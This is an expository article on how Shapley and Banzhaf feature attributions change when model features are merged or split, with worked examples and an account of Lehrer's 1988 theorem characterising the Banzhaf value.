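# Why Shapley values change when features are merged: Lehrer's theorem and the attribution of feature groups

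## Features as players: the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the merged game

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint undertaking among its participants. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can achieve together and how they might split the result. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain predictions, treating the features of an input (such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts) as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds. Each feature's share, or attribution, serves as a measure of how much that feature mattered to a particular prediction. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source package SHAP as the most widely adopted implementation of this method.

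Shapley values depend on what counts as one feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 if conditions A, B and C all hold and 0 otherwise, and all three hold for a given input. The conditions play identical roles, so each gets an attribution of 1/3. If we instead treat A and B as a single feature, without changing the model or the input, the combined feature gets 1/2, whereas A and B separately had a total of 2/3. C's attribution rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

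Unlike the closely related Shapley value, the Banzhaf value of a feature made by merging two others is exactly the sum of their individual values. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, uses this property in a characterisation of the Banzhaf value. Explaining why the two values differ requires a few definitions.

### From a prediction to a game

A game is a function v that assigns a number to every set of players, with v(∅) = 0. Any set of players is called a coalition, including the empty set and the set N of all n players. The worth of a coalition S is v(S).

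When the thing to explain is a prediction, the players are the features. Three ingredients then determine v: the model f, the input x, and a baseline x′, which is a reference input whose values stand in for the features outside a coalition. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, write the game as

v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) − f(x′).

The worth of a coalition is the model's output when the coalition's features have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values, minus the output when every feature has its baseline value. The empty coalition is therefore worth zero, and the coalition of all features is worth f(x) − f(x′), which is the quantity the explanation has to divide up.

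Changing one feature at a time and watching the output can miss features that matter, as an example from Patel and colleagues shows. A model rejects a loan applicant who has an income of 20k and debts of 90k. Raising the income alone would not get the applicant the loan, and neither would lowering the debts alone, so a one-at-a-time test would find that neither mattered. The game instead assigns a value to every set of features. Let an output of 1 stand for rejection, and let the baseline be an applicant with a high income and low debts who gets the loan. Then the low income alone is worth 1, the high debts alone are worth 1, and the two together are also worth 1.

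Patel and colleagues mention an all-zero input and an input of average values as possible baselines, and the choice can change the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Each feature gets 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0), but the second gets everything if the baseline is (1, 0), because the first then equals its baseline value.

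Other definitions of v average over data instead of using one baseline. The marginal version fills in the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional version averages only over cases that agree with x on S. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on estimating this version, calls it the standard choice. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, stress that the usual axioms concern how to divide v and do not help in choosing it. A theorem about merging players therefore applies to all these games, as long as v does not change when the players merge.

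### Two ways of averaging

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in worth when i joins. It usually depends on which features are already in S. In the three-condition model with a baseline at which all three conditions fail, C adds nothing to the coalition {A} and adds 1 to {A, B}. A single score for C has to average over such cases, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values do this with different weights.

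For the Shapley value, imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution at the moment it joins:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The factorials count orders. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features that come before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after. In the three-condition model only the last condition to arrive changes the output. Each condition comes last in two of the six orders, which gives it 2/6, or 1/3.

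The case for this particular average rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions of all features sum to v(N), the whole output under explanation.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds the same amount, its own stand-alone worth, to every coalition gets exactly that worth. A feature that the model ignores gets zero.
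- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games on the same players, each player's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four axioms, though counting them as four is a convention. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives Shapley's own list as three, with an efficiency axiom that also covers players who contribute nothing. Sarpong and Commey apply the dummy axiom only to players who add nothing to any coalition, whom game theorists call null players. The resulting rule is the same.

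None of the four axioms, in this form, relates a game to one with fewer players. Symmetry and efficiency each apply to a single game, and additivity applies only to games with the same players. The change from 2/3 to 1/2 therefore violates none of the axioms.

The Banzhaf value ignores orders and counts every coalition of the other features once:

βᵢ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ × Σ (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

with the sum again over all S that do not contain i. One can picture a fair coin toss for each of the other features to decide whether it is in. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, find this easier to interpret than the Shapley value: it is the expected change in the prediction when the feature joins. In the three-condition model C faces four possible coalitions of the other two, and it makes a difference only to {A, B}. Its Banzhaf value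 is 1/4, and so are those of A and B.

The idea comes from the study of voting. A voter's Banzhaf index depends on the number of ways that voter can swing the outcome, while the Shapley index counts the orders of support in which the voter is pivotal, as Dubey and Shapley (1979) explain in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*.

The three Banzhaf values in the example add up to 3/4, although the model's output is 1. The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, dummy and additivity but generally fails efficiency, as *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) also notes when comparing the two formulas. Anyone who wants attributions that account for the whole output therefore has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

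*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) plots the Shapley and Banzhaf weights for eight players. Under Shapley, every coalition size has the same total weight, 1/8, so the empty coalition counts as much as all 35 coalitions of three players. Under Banzhaf, each of the 128 coalitions has weight 1/128, and those with three or four members make up more than half of the total weight. Yet the resulting rankings can be very similar. Karczmarz and colleagues compared the two values on tree-based models, and on three datasets a single swap was enough, on average, to turn the Shapley ordering of the top ten features into the Banzhaf ordering. The choice of value may therefore make little difference to someone who only wants to rank a fixed list of features.

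### Dividends

Both formulas become much easier to handle after one change of bookkeeping. The dividend of a coalition is the part of v that arises only when all its members are present. (The literature also calls it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi.) For a single feature it is just v({i}). For a pair it is the worth of the pair minus the worth of each member alone. In general, one takes the worth of the coalition and subtracts the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it, which works out to

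d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) v(R), with the sum over all R contained in T.

The worth of any coalition is then the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions inside it, so the dividends contain the same information as v. In the three-condition model, the only nonzero dividend is that of {A, B, C}, which is 1. Dividends can also be negative. In the loan case, low income and high debts each have a dividend of 1, while the pair has a dividend of −1, because either one is enough for a rejection and adding the other changes nothing.

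Consider a game that consists of one dividend of size 1 on a coalition T with t members. A member of T makes a difference, of exactly 1, only if the other t − 1 members are already there. In a random order this happens when the member comes last among the t, which has probability 1/t. With coin tosses it happens when all t − 1 of the others come up "in", which has probability 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. Features outside T never make a difference and get nothing. Since both values satisfy additivity, and both scale with the size of the dividend, the general formulas follow by adding up:

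φᵢ = Σ d(T) / |T| and βᵢ = Σ d(T) / 2^(|T| − 1),

where both sums run over the coalitions T that contain i. Il Idrissi and colleagues present the Shapley half of this as an equal sharing of every dividend, and Patel and colleagues derive the Banzhaf share within a more general result about interactions.

For example, the function f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, has a dividend of 1 on each of the coalitions {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}.

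| Feature | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 7/4 |
| x₂ | 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 |
| x₃ | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total | 3 | 11/4 |

The two columns differ only in the last term of each sum. The Shapley and Banzhaf shares of a dividend on one or two players are identical, so a model whose features interact at most in pairs gets the same attributions from both. The shares differ for dividends on three or more players. The Banzhaf shares add up to 3/4 of a dividend on three players, 1/2 of a dividend on four, and 5/16 of a dividend on five.

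### The merged game

Now let T be a set of features that someone wants to treat as one, and let m be the single player that replaces them. The merged game w has as its players m and all the features outside T, and its worths come straight from v:

w(S) = v(S) if m is not in S, and
w(S) = v((S without m) ∪ T) if m is in S.

The features in T are either all at their actual values or all at the baseline. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, pictures the merger of two players as one of them ceasing to be a separate player and sitting on the other's shoulders. Naudot and colleagues define the same kind of merger for a complete partition of the features into blocks.

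Merging the features in T removes the coalitions that contain some but not all of them, and every remaining coalition keeps its worth. If T has t members, the number of coalitions falls from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁺¹. In the three-condition model, merging A and B reduces the eight coalitions to four: the empty one, {AB}, {C} and {AB, C}, of which only the last has nonzero worth.

In *Why Groups Matter*, Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) write out the Shapley value for a group of two features with one feature outside it. The group gets the average of v({A, B}) and v({A, B, C}) − v({C}), which here is the average of 0 and 1, or the 1/2 from the opening example. Before the merge, A or B came last in four of the six orders of three players, while AB comes last in one of the two orders that remain. The game still has a single dividend of 1, but it now belongs to a coalition of two players, so each gets half.

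With two players, the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas coincide, so the Banzhaf value of AB is also 1/2. A and B had Banzhaf values of 1/4 each, which add up to the same amount. Game theorists call this property, that a merged pair's value equals the sum of its members' values, 2-efficiency. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, a 2025 paper on computing such values, recommends it for settings where players combine into subgroups, such as federated learning (training one model on data that stays with many separate clients) when clients pool their contributions.

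Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different partitions are not directly comparable, because changing the partition changes the game. This is mathematically correct, but readers usually receive an explanation as a list of features with numbers attached, with no indication of how else the features could have been grouped.

### Merging, recoding, coarsening and retraining

Lehrer's theorem is about the step from v to w, which leaves the model, the input and the baseline unchanged. The choice of whether to merge features comes up whenever software splits one attribute into several columns. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, encode race as a set of yes-or-no columns, one per category, and add up the columns' attributions to estimate the total effect of race. They could instead have treated the columns as a single player, which can give a different total under the Shapley value.

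The theorem doesn't cover other changes to features that sound much like merging, such as recording the same information differently. Chen and colleagues discuss a credit model with two features, the number of payments less than three months late and the number more than three months late. A lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Either pair can be calculated from the other, so one can rewrite the model to give every applicant the same prediction. Their model adds one point for each short delay and two for each long one. The rewritten model adds one point for every late payment and one more for each long delay.

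The game is still different. Take an applicant with one short and two long delays, and a baseline of zeros. In the original coding, the coalition that contains only the number of long delays contributes four points. In the new coding, the same coalition contributes only two, because it combines two long delays with a total of zero, which strictly means minus two short delays. Coalitions that contain both numbers or neither have the same worth in both codings. So recoding changes the worth of the coalitions that contain only one of the two numbers, whereas merging removes those coalitions.

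Coarsening a feature merges some of its values, which loses information. Hwang and colleagues put ages into ranges, so that a 30-year-old might become someone "below 50", and they combine racial categories, for example White and Black into one. The combined category no longer shows which of the two applies, whereas a single player made of separate White and Black columns would keep that information. If the model expects an exact age, someone also has to choose a number to represent each range, such as the median age within it, which Hwang and colleagues use in one illustration. The explainer then runs the model on an input that may differ from the real one, so the output to be divided can change even if no players are merged.

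Finally, one can train a new model on the new features, which replaces f. Attributions may then change simply because the new model has learned something different. Hwang and colleagues retrain in their sensitivity experiments, where they coarsen age or race and train a new classifier each time. In their attack experiments, which test whether a company could hide its model's use of a protected feature, they train on the original data, hold the model fixed, and change only the explainer's input. Retraining can also be part of the definition of v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists earlier work that trained a separate model for every subset of the features. Merging two players in such a game leaves each coalition's trained model unchanged, so Lehrer's theorem applies, but retraining on a table with a combined column produces a different game.

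## Direct calculation: how much merging changes a Shapley value

The Shapley value divides each coalition's dividend equally among its members. When two features are merged, each coalition that contained both has one member fewer, so each share of its dividend is larger, but the merged feature gets only one share where the pair got two. Adding up the net changes over these coalitions gives an exact formula for the merging difference (the value of the merged feature minus the sum of the separate values).

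### The formula for two features

Merge features i and j into one player m, and take a coalition T with t members and dividend d(T). The effect depends on how many of the two features T contains:

- Neither: i and j received nothing from d(T), and m receives nothing either.
- Only one: m takes that feature's place. T still has t members, so m receives the same share, d(T)/t.
- Both: i and j used to receive d(T)/t each. T now has t − 1 members, and m receives d(T)/(t − 1).

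The joint attribution therefore changes only through coalitions that contain both features. Each of them changes it by

d(T)/(t − 1) − 2d(T)/t = −d(T)(t − 2) / (t(t − 1)),

and the merging difference is the sum of these changes:

φₘ(w) − φᵢ(v) − φⱼ(v) = −Σ d(T)(|T| − 2) / (|T|(|T| − 1)), with the sum over all T that contain i and j.

If T is the pair {i, j}, the factor |T| − 2 is zero. Before the merger, i and j each received half of that dividend, and afterwards m receives all of it. An interaction between i and a third feature, without j, doesn't matter either, since m replaces i in it. Only interactions that include i, j and at least one other feature make a difference.

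We return to the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 11/6 and 5/6, which add up to 8/3. If we merge the two features, the terms x₁ and x₁x₂ still contribute 2 to their joint attribution, but the contribution of x₁x₂x₃ falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The merged feature therefore gets 5/2, which is 1/6 less than the sum of the separate values.

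That 1/6 goes to x₃, whose attribution rises from 1/3 to 1/2. In general, a third feature k in T receives d(T)/t before the merge and d(T)/(t − 1) after it, a gain of d(T)/(t(t − 1)). The gains of the t − 2 such features add up to the pair's loss, so the attributions still sum to the model's output. Over the whole game, k's attribution changes by the sum of d(T)/(|T|(|T| − 1)) over all T that contain i, j and k. McQuillin and Sugden (2018), in *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value*, call such effects merge-externalities and use a condition on them to characterise the Shapley value.

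The merging difference can be zero even though other attributions change. Consider x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃x₄, again with all features at 1 and a baseline of zeros. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 1/12 each, and merging them gives 1/6, the exact sum. But the Shapley value of x₃ doubles from 1/12 to 1/6, and that of x₄ falls from −1/4 to −1/3. *Disjointly productive players and the Shapley value* (Besner, 2021) gives a condition that rules this out. Two players are disjointly productive if neither affects what the other adds to any coalition, which means that every coalition containing both has a dividend of zero. Merging two such players leaves everyone else's Shapley value unchanged.

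### Three models with three features

In the table, A, B and C are yes-or-no conditions that all hold for the input and all fail at the baseline.

| The output is 1 if | Dividend of each single feature | Dividend of each pair | Dividend of all three | A and B, summed | AB, merged | C, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three hold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| at least one holds | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 |
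| at least two hold | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3, 0 |

With three features, only the coalition containing all of them can contribute to the merging difference, which is −1/6 of that coalition's dividend. In the "at least two" model that dividend is −2, because the three pairs contribute 1 each but the model's output with all three features is 1, not 3. The merging difference is therefore +1/3. It is positive because the merged feature AB reaches the threshold by itself, so C can no longer change the output.

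So a merger can lower or raise the joint attribution. The individual attributions don't determine which happens, since every feature gets 1/3 in all three models.

With more features, the "at least two" model is the typical one. Let there be n conditions, and let the output be 1 if at least q of them hold. By symmetry each condition gets 1/n, so any two get 2/n in total. Merging two of them leaves n − 1 players, and the merged feature changes the output if exactly q − 1 or q − 2 of the others have arrived before it. For thresholds from 2 to n − 1, both numbers are possible, and the merged feature gets 2/(n − 1). If the threshold is 1 or n, only one of them is possible, and the merged feature gets 1/(n − 1). With ten conditions, the pair's attribution goes from 0.20 to 0.22 for every threshold from 2 to 9, and to 0.11 if the model requires one condition or all ten. Merging raises the attribution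 in eight of these ten models, but the decrease in the other two is much larger.

### What the other features do to the pair

Dividends of large coalitions are hard to picture. The same merging difference also follows from how i and j interact when a set S of other features is already present. Define

D(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

If D(S) is positive, i and j add more to S together than they do separately, and economists call them complements. If it is negative, they are substitutes. Rewriting the formula in these terms gives a merging difference of

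Σ s!(n − 2 − s)!(n − 2 − 2s) / n! × D(S),

where S runs over all coalitions without i and j, and s is the size of S. The factor n − 2 − 2s is positive if S contains fewer than half of the other features and negative if it contains more than half. Merging therefore raises the pair's attribution if the two are more complementary in small coalitions than in large ones.

With three features, the difference is (D(∅) − D({C}))/6. In the "all three" model, A and B have no interaction without C and are complements when C is present, so the difference is (0 − 1)/6. In the "at least one" model, they are substitutes without C, because either is enough, and have no interaction when C is present, because C alone is enough. The difference is (−1 − 0)/6. In the "at least two" model, they are complements without C and substitutes with it, so the difference is (1 + 1)/6.

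Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, proved the general version of this pattern. Merging two players raises their combined value if the other players reduce the pair's complementarity, and lowers it if the other players increase that complementarity. The result covers a family of values that average over orders of arrival, including the Shapley value. Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014), in *The Shapley Group Value*, point out that whether the two players are complements or substitutes to begin with doesn't determine whether merging helps them. A and B never act as substitutes in the "all three" model and never act as complements in the "at least one" model, yet merging lowers their combined value by 1/6 in both.

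### Counting features or counting groups

People who group features usually want to group all of them, for instance into location, income and age. Each group can then be given a number in two obvious ways. The summed Shapley value is the sum of the Shapley values of the group's members, and the group Shapley value is the group's Shapley value in a new game whose players are the groups. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) treats both, and calls sums "trivial" group explanations because they make no use of the grouping.

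Dividends show what separates them. Suppose an interaction T involves t features from g different groups, and c of those features belong to group G. Then G receives the fraction c/t of the dividend if we sum, because each feature brings one share. In the game between groups it receives 1/g, because each group has one share no matter how many features it supplies. The group Shapley value of G minus its summed Shapley value is therefore

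Σ d(T)(1/g − c/t), with the sum over all T that contain a member of G.

When an interaction involves three location features, two income features and one age feature, summing the features' Shapley values gives the location, income and age groups 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of its dividend, respectively. The game between groups gives each group 1/3. The two rules agree on an interaction if all its features are in one group, or if it includes the same number of features from each group involved.

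If we merge only one group and leave the other features separate, g equals t − c + 1 and each term becomes −d(T)(c − 1)(t − c) / (t(t − c + 1)). The factor multiplying d(T) is never positive. This explains why merging a group never lowers its total if every coalition with a positive dividend either lies inside the group or shares at most one player with it. *On merge properties of the Shapley value* (Derks and Tijs, 2000) proves this condition. The "at least two" model meets it, since its only coalition of three has a negative dividend. Derks and Tijs were looking for classes of games in which players can merge without loss, and found two that arise from telecommunication problems.

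The difference between the merged and summed values is largest when a big group takes part in an interaction with only a few outsiders. Flores and colleagues work out the case in which all n players are necessary. A group of c players then has a merged value of 1/(n − c + 1) and a summed value of c/n. For nine players out of ten, the merged value is 1/2 and the summed value is 9/10. If all ten merge, the two values are equal, because the group receives the entire output either way.

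Flores and colleagues also show that the two rules can be derived from axioms that differ in one requirement. Only the group Shapley value satisfies three axioms on the value of a group and the requirement that this value be 1/(n − c + 1) in this one kind of game. If the required value is c/n instead, only the summed Shapley value satisfies them all. Choosing between the rules therefore amounts to deciding whether nine indispensable features count as nine parties or as one.

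Whether we sum or merge can also change which group ranks highest. Flores and colleagues give the example of a network of nine people, in which two central figures have three contacts each and a go-between connects the two. A coalition is worth 1 if it has at least two members and they can all reach one another through the coalition, and 0 otherwise. The central figures have the highest individual Shapley values, 139/360 each, and the go-between has 130/360. If we sum, the two central figures form the best pair, with 0.77 against 0.75 for one of them plus the go-between. If we merge, the central figures have 0.50 and the other pair has 0.67, because the central figures can't reach each other without the go-between.

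Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, find both rules unsatisfactory. In their example, A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and nobody else cooperates. The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} both have a value of 1, whether we sum or merge, but removing A and B loses one unit while removing A and C loses two. Kępczyński and Skibski propose counting one share of every dividend that involves the group, however many members take part, which gives {A, B} a value of 1/2 and {A, C} a value of 1. They are measuring something different, how much the loss of the group would hurt, but their example also shows that two features can have a merging difference of zero without being independent, since A and B produce nothing without each other.

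### Splitting one source into several columns

Data preparation often splits one feature into several, which is the reverse of merging. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 if an applicant has a valid identity document and a sufficient income, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline where both conditions fail, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. Now suppose the document check is split into three columns (name, number and expiry date), all of which must be valid. The model gives every applicant the same output as before, but there are now four necessary features, each with a value of 1/4. The document's total has risen from 1/2 to 3/4, and income's value has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4.

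More columns can also mean a smaller total. If the three columns are redundant records of the same check and the model accepts any one of them, income makes a difference whenever at least one record comes before it in the order. This happens in 3/4 of all orders, so income gets 3/4 and the document's three columns total 1/4.

| Columns for the document | Summed value if all are necessary | Summed value if any one is enough | Group value |
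|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 1/2 |

With k columns, the summed value is k/(k + 1) if all are necessary and 1/(k + 1) if any one of them is enough. The group value stays at 1/2 because the game between document and income is the same in every row.

The redundant columns need not even appear in the model. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* considers the model f = X₂X₃, which ignores a third available feature, X₁. All features average zero, and X₃ is independent of the other two. In the marginal version of the game, the group {X₁, X₂} has a summed value of X₂X₃/2. The conditional version takes account of what X₁ reveals about X₂, and the summed value becomes

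X₂X₃/2 − E[X₂ | X₁]X₃/6,

where E[X₂ | X₁] is the expected value of X₂ given X₁. If X₁ is an exact copy of X₂, this is X₂X₃/3, the same third that two redundant columns have in the table. A correlation in the data has created a three-way interaction in the game, although the model itself contains only a product of two features. Merging X₁ and X₂ brings the group back to X₂X₃/2.

That is an argument for the group Shapley value when the features in a group carry much the same information. The paper makes a similar argument that such features tend to change together, so it is natural to treat them as one player. The argument is weaker for a group like the three document columns, because each column covers a different requirement and someone might reasonably want three requirements to count for more than one.

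### Bargaining and voting

Game theorists knew of this effect long before anyone used Shapley values to explain models. Harsanyi described it in 1977 as a paradox of joint bargaining. When three people can share a sum of money only if all of them agree, two of them do worse by bargaining as one. This is the "all three" model with people instead of conditions. Besner notes that the paradox holds for every rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry, and reports Chae and Heidhues's (2004) explanation that players who merge exchange several "rights to talk" for one.

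*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012) analyses a bargaining procedure in which all players keep the same chance of making a proposal after they join a coalition. The outcome is a weighted Shapley value in the game between coalitions, with each coalition's size as its weight. Dividends are then split between groups in proportion to their sizes, so AB again gets 2/3 in the "all three" model.

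Vidal-Puga finds that the paradox disappears in convex games, in which a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. The "at least one" model isn't convex, and there the weights lower AB's value. AB and C each have a dividend of 1 and share a dividend of −1. With weights of two to one, AB takes 2/3 of the deduction and gets 1/3, less than the 1/2 it gets without weights.

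The main early results for voting games are in Haller's *Collusion Properties of Values* (1994), which studies two kinds of agreement between a pair of voters. In a proxy agreement, one voter takes over the other's power and the other becomes irrelevant. Besner explains that this is equivalent to a merger for the Shapley value, because removing a player who adds nothing leaves everyone else's value unchanged. Haller showed that a proxy agreement can reduce the pair's total Shapley value in some games with weighted votes, but never in non-trivial majority games where each voter has one vote. This is consistent with the calculation for n conditions, where two voters lose by merging only if the rule requires every vote or just one.

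Under an association agreement, both voters stay in the game and either can bring in the other. If A and B do this in the "all three" model, a coalition succeeds if it contains C and at least one of A and B. A and B are then redundant columns, and their total Shapley value falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Haller found that association weakens a pair in one-vote-each majority games if the quorum is high enough. The sum of the pair's Banzhaf values stays the same under both kinds of agreement.

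Merging can change players' total Shapley value even in convex games. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal 2005), a working paper whose journal version came out in 2012, gives two convex games in which mergers have opposite effects. In the first, coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. Each player's Shapley value is 9/4, and merging two players raises their total from 9/2 to 14/3. The formula gives the same increase, since the dividend of all four players is −1 and the merging difference is 2/12, or 1/6. The second game has three players. Smaller coalitions are worth one unit per member, and all three players together are worth a, where a is greater than 3. The dividend of the full coalition is a − 3, and merging two players lowers their total by (a − 3)/6.

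Knudsen and Østerdal also show that replacing the Shapley value with another efficient rule wouldn't remove the problem. No rule that divides the whole output and ignores the players' names can make every merger and every split neutral, even if it only has to handle convex games whose worths never fall as players join. The "all three" model shows why, since any such rule must give each condition a third before the merger and each party half afterwards. However, a rule due to Dutta and Ray never rewards a merger on convex games. It picks the most equal division among those that give every coalition at least its own worth.

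Giving up symmetry instead of efficiency doesn't help much. In *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, Cho and Ju (2016) study association agreements in which players can associate only if they are connected in a network. If the network contains a cycle, no rule can be neutral to all these agreements, divide the whole output, and give nothing to players who add nothing. If there are three or more players and any two can associate, the network contains a cycle. If the network is a tree, such rules exist. With A, B and C connected in a line, one such rule always adds the players in the order C, B, A and gives each its marginal contribution. Associating A with B leaves their total unchanged. But in the "all three" model, this rule gives A the entire output and B and C nothing, even though the three conditions play identical roles.

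## What Lehrer proved in 1988

The Banzhaf value of a merged pair always equals the sum of the two players' separate values, but the Banzhaf value is not efficient. Lehrer proved that it is the only rule that has this additive property along with three standard ones. His two main theorems use a weaker requirement, that merging two players never lowers their total.

### The two theorems

Here, a value is a rule that assigns a number to each player in every game, whatever the number of players. It must cover games of different sizes because merging two players turns a game with n players into one with n − 1.

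Game theorists had characterised the Banzhaf value before 1988, usually with some substitute for efficiency. *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, the lecture notes of Casajus, Kohl and Näther (2013), includes one that requires the attributions to add up to the sum of |T|d(T)/2^(|T| − 1) over all coalitions T. Only the Banzhaf value satisfies this condition along with additivity, symmetry and a value of zero for players who add nothing. But it is hard to see why anyone would want that total unless they already wanted the Banzhaf value.

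Lehrer's substitute is easier to judge on its merits. If m is the player made by merging i and j, and w is the merged game, then

φₘ(w) ≥ φᵢ(v) + φⱼ(v) for every game v and every two players i and j.

Lehrer called this superadditivity, which is also the name of a property of games, so "merging axiom" is clearer here.

Theorem B covers all games. It states that the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies additivity, dummy, symmetry and the merging axiom.

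Theorem A is the counterpart for simple games, in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1. Most simple games in the literature describe votes, but a yes-or-no classifier also produces one if its output at the baseline is 0. Additivity is of little use here, since a coalition worth 1 in each of two simple games is worth 2 in their sum. Lehrer therefore used the transfer axiom, which Dubey had introduced in 1975:

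φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

In this formula, v and w are any two simple games with the same players. A coalition is worth 1 in v ∨ w if it is worth 1 in at least one of the two games, and in v ∧ w if it is worth 1 in both. On simple games, the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies transfer, dummy, symmetry and the merging axiom.

Both theorems also hold with a variant of the merging axiom in which the merged player m can act as i, as j or as both. When m joins a coalition S of other players, the new coalition is worth the largest of v(S ∪ {i}), v(S ∪ {j}) and v(S ∪ {i, j}). This makes sense for two merged firms that can leave one of their plants idle. It has no obvious meaning for features, because a merged feature is either entirely at its actual values or entirely at the baseline.

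### How the inequality becomes an equality

The merging axiom allows a pair to gain from merging, but additivity rules this out. Let −v be the game v with the sign of every coalition's worth reversed. If v explains a model's probability of approving a loan, −v explains its probability of rejecting it, because whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount.

The games v and −v add up to the game in which every coalition is worth zero. Additivity gives every player zero in that game, so φ(−v) = −φ(v). Merging i and j in −v also gives exactly −w. Applying the merging axiom to v and then to −v yields

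φₘ(w) ≥ φᵢ(v) + φⱼ(v) and −φₘ(w) ≥ −φᵢ(v) − φⱼ(v).

Both can hold only if φₘ(w) = φᵢ(v) + φⱼ(v), which is 2-efficiency. In the loan example, any merger that raised the pair's attribution for approval would lower its attribution for rejection and so violate the axiom.

The argument only works if the axiom applies to −v as well as to v. Casajus gives an example using superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no common members are worth at least as much together as apart. Replacing v with −v usually destroys this property. If we consider only superadditive games, the rule that gives each player its stand-alone worth satisfies additivity, dummy, symmetry and the merging axiom, but it isn't the Banzhaf value.

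Simple games have no negative worths, so Theorem A needs a different proof. Suppose one lender rejects applicants for low income alone, and another for high debts alone. By the dummy axiom, low income gets 1 and high debts get 0 with the first lender, and the reverse holds for the second, so the four values add up to 2. Now take a third lender who rejects applicants with either problem, and a fourth who rejects only those with both. By transfer, the two features' values with these lenders must also add up to 2. But with either lender, merging the features leaves one player worth 1, so the merging axiom limits the pair's total to 1. Both totals must therefore be exactly 1.

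The variant with a maximum needs an extra step, because changing the sign turns the largest of three numbers into the smallest. Casajus shows that additivity is no longer enough. The rule that gives each player i in an n-player game v({i})/2ⁿ⁻¹ satisfies additivity and the variant but not the original merging axiom. It fails the dummy axiom, which the proof needs. One can add stand-alone amounts to i and j that are large enough for the maximum always to be reached with both players included, so that the variant coincides with the original axiom. Dummy and additivity determine exactly how much the added amounts contribute to each side of the inequality, so one can subtract them again.

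Once we have 2-efficiency, the rest of Theorem B takes only a few lines. Consider a game with a single dividend of size c, on a coalition T:

- If T has one member, the dummy axiom gives that member c.
- If T has two members, merging them produces the previous case. Their values add up to c, and by symmetry each gets c/2.
- If T has three members, merging two of them leaves a dividend on two players. The merged player gets c/2, so each of the two gets c/4.

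Each further member of T halves the value again, so each member receives c/2^(|T| − 1), the Banzhaf share. Players outside T receive nothing, by the dummy axiom. Every game is a sum of games with a single dividend, so additivity extends the result to all games.

### From two players to any number

Remark 3 of Lehrer's paper states that the Banzhaf value is also the only value that satisfies 2-efficiency and agrees with the Banzhaf value on all two-player games. This uniqueness result does not list additivity or symmetry as conditions.

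The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same when there are only two features. So someone who accepts the Shapley value in that case, and wants merging two features never to change their total attribution, has to use the Banzhaf value for three or more.

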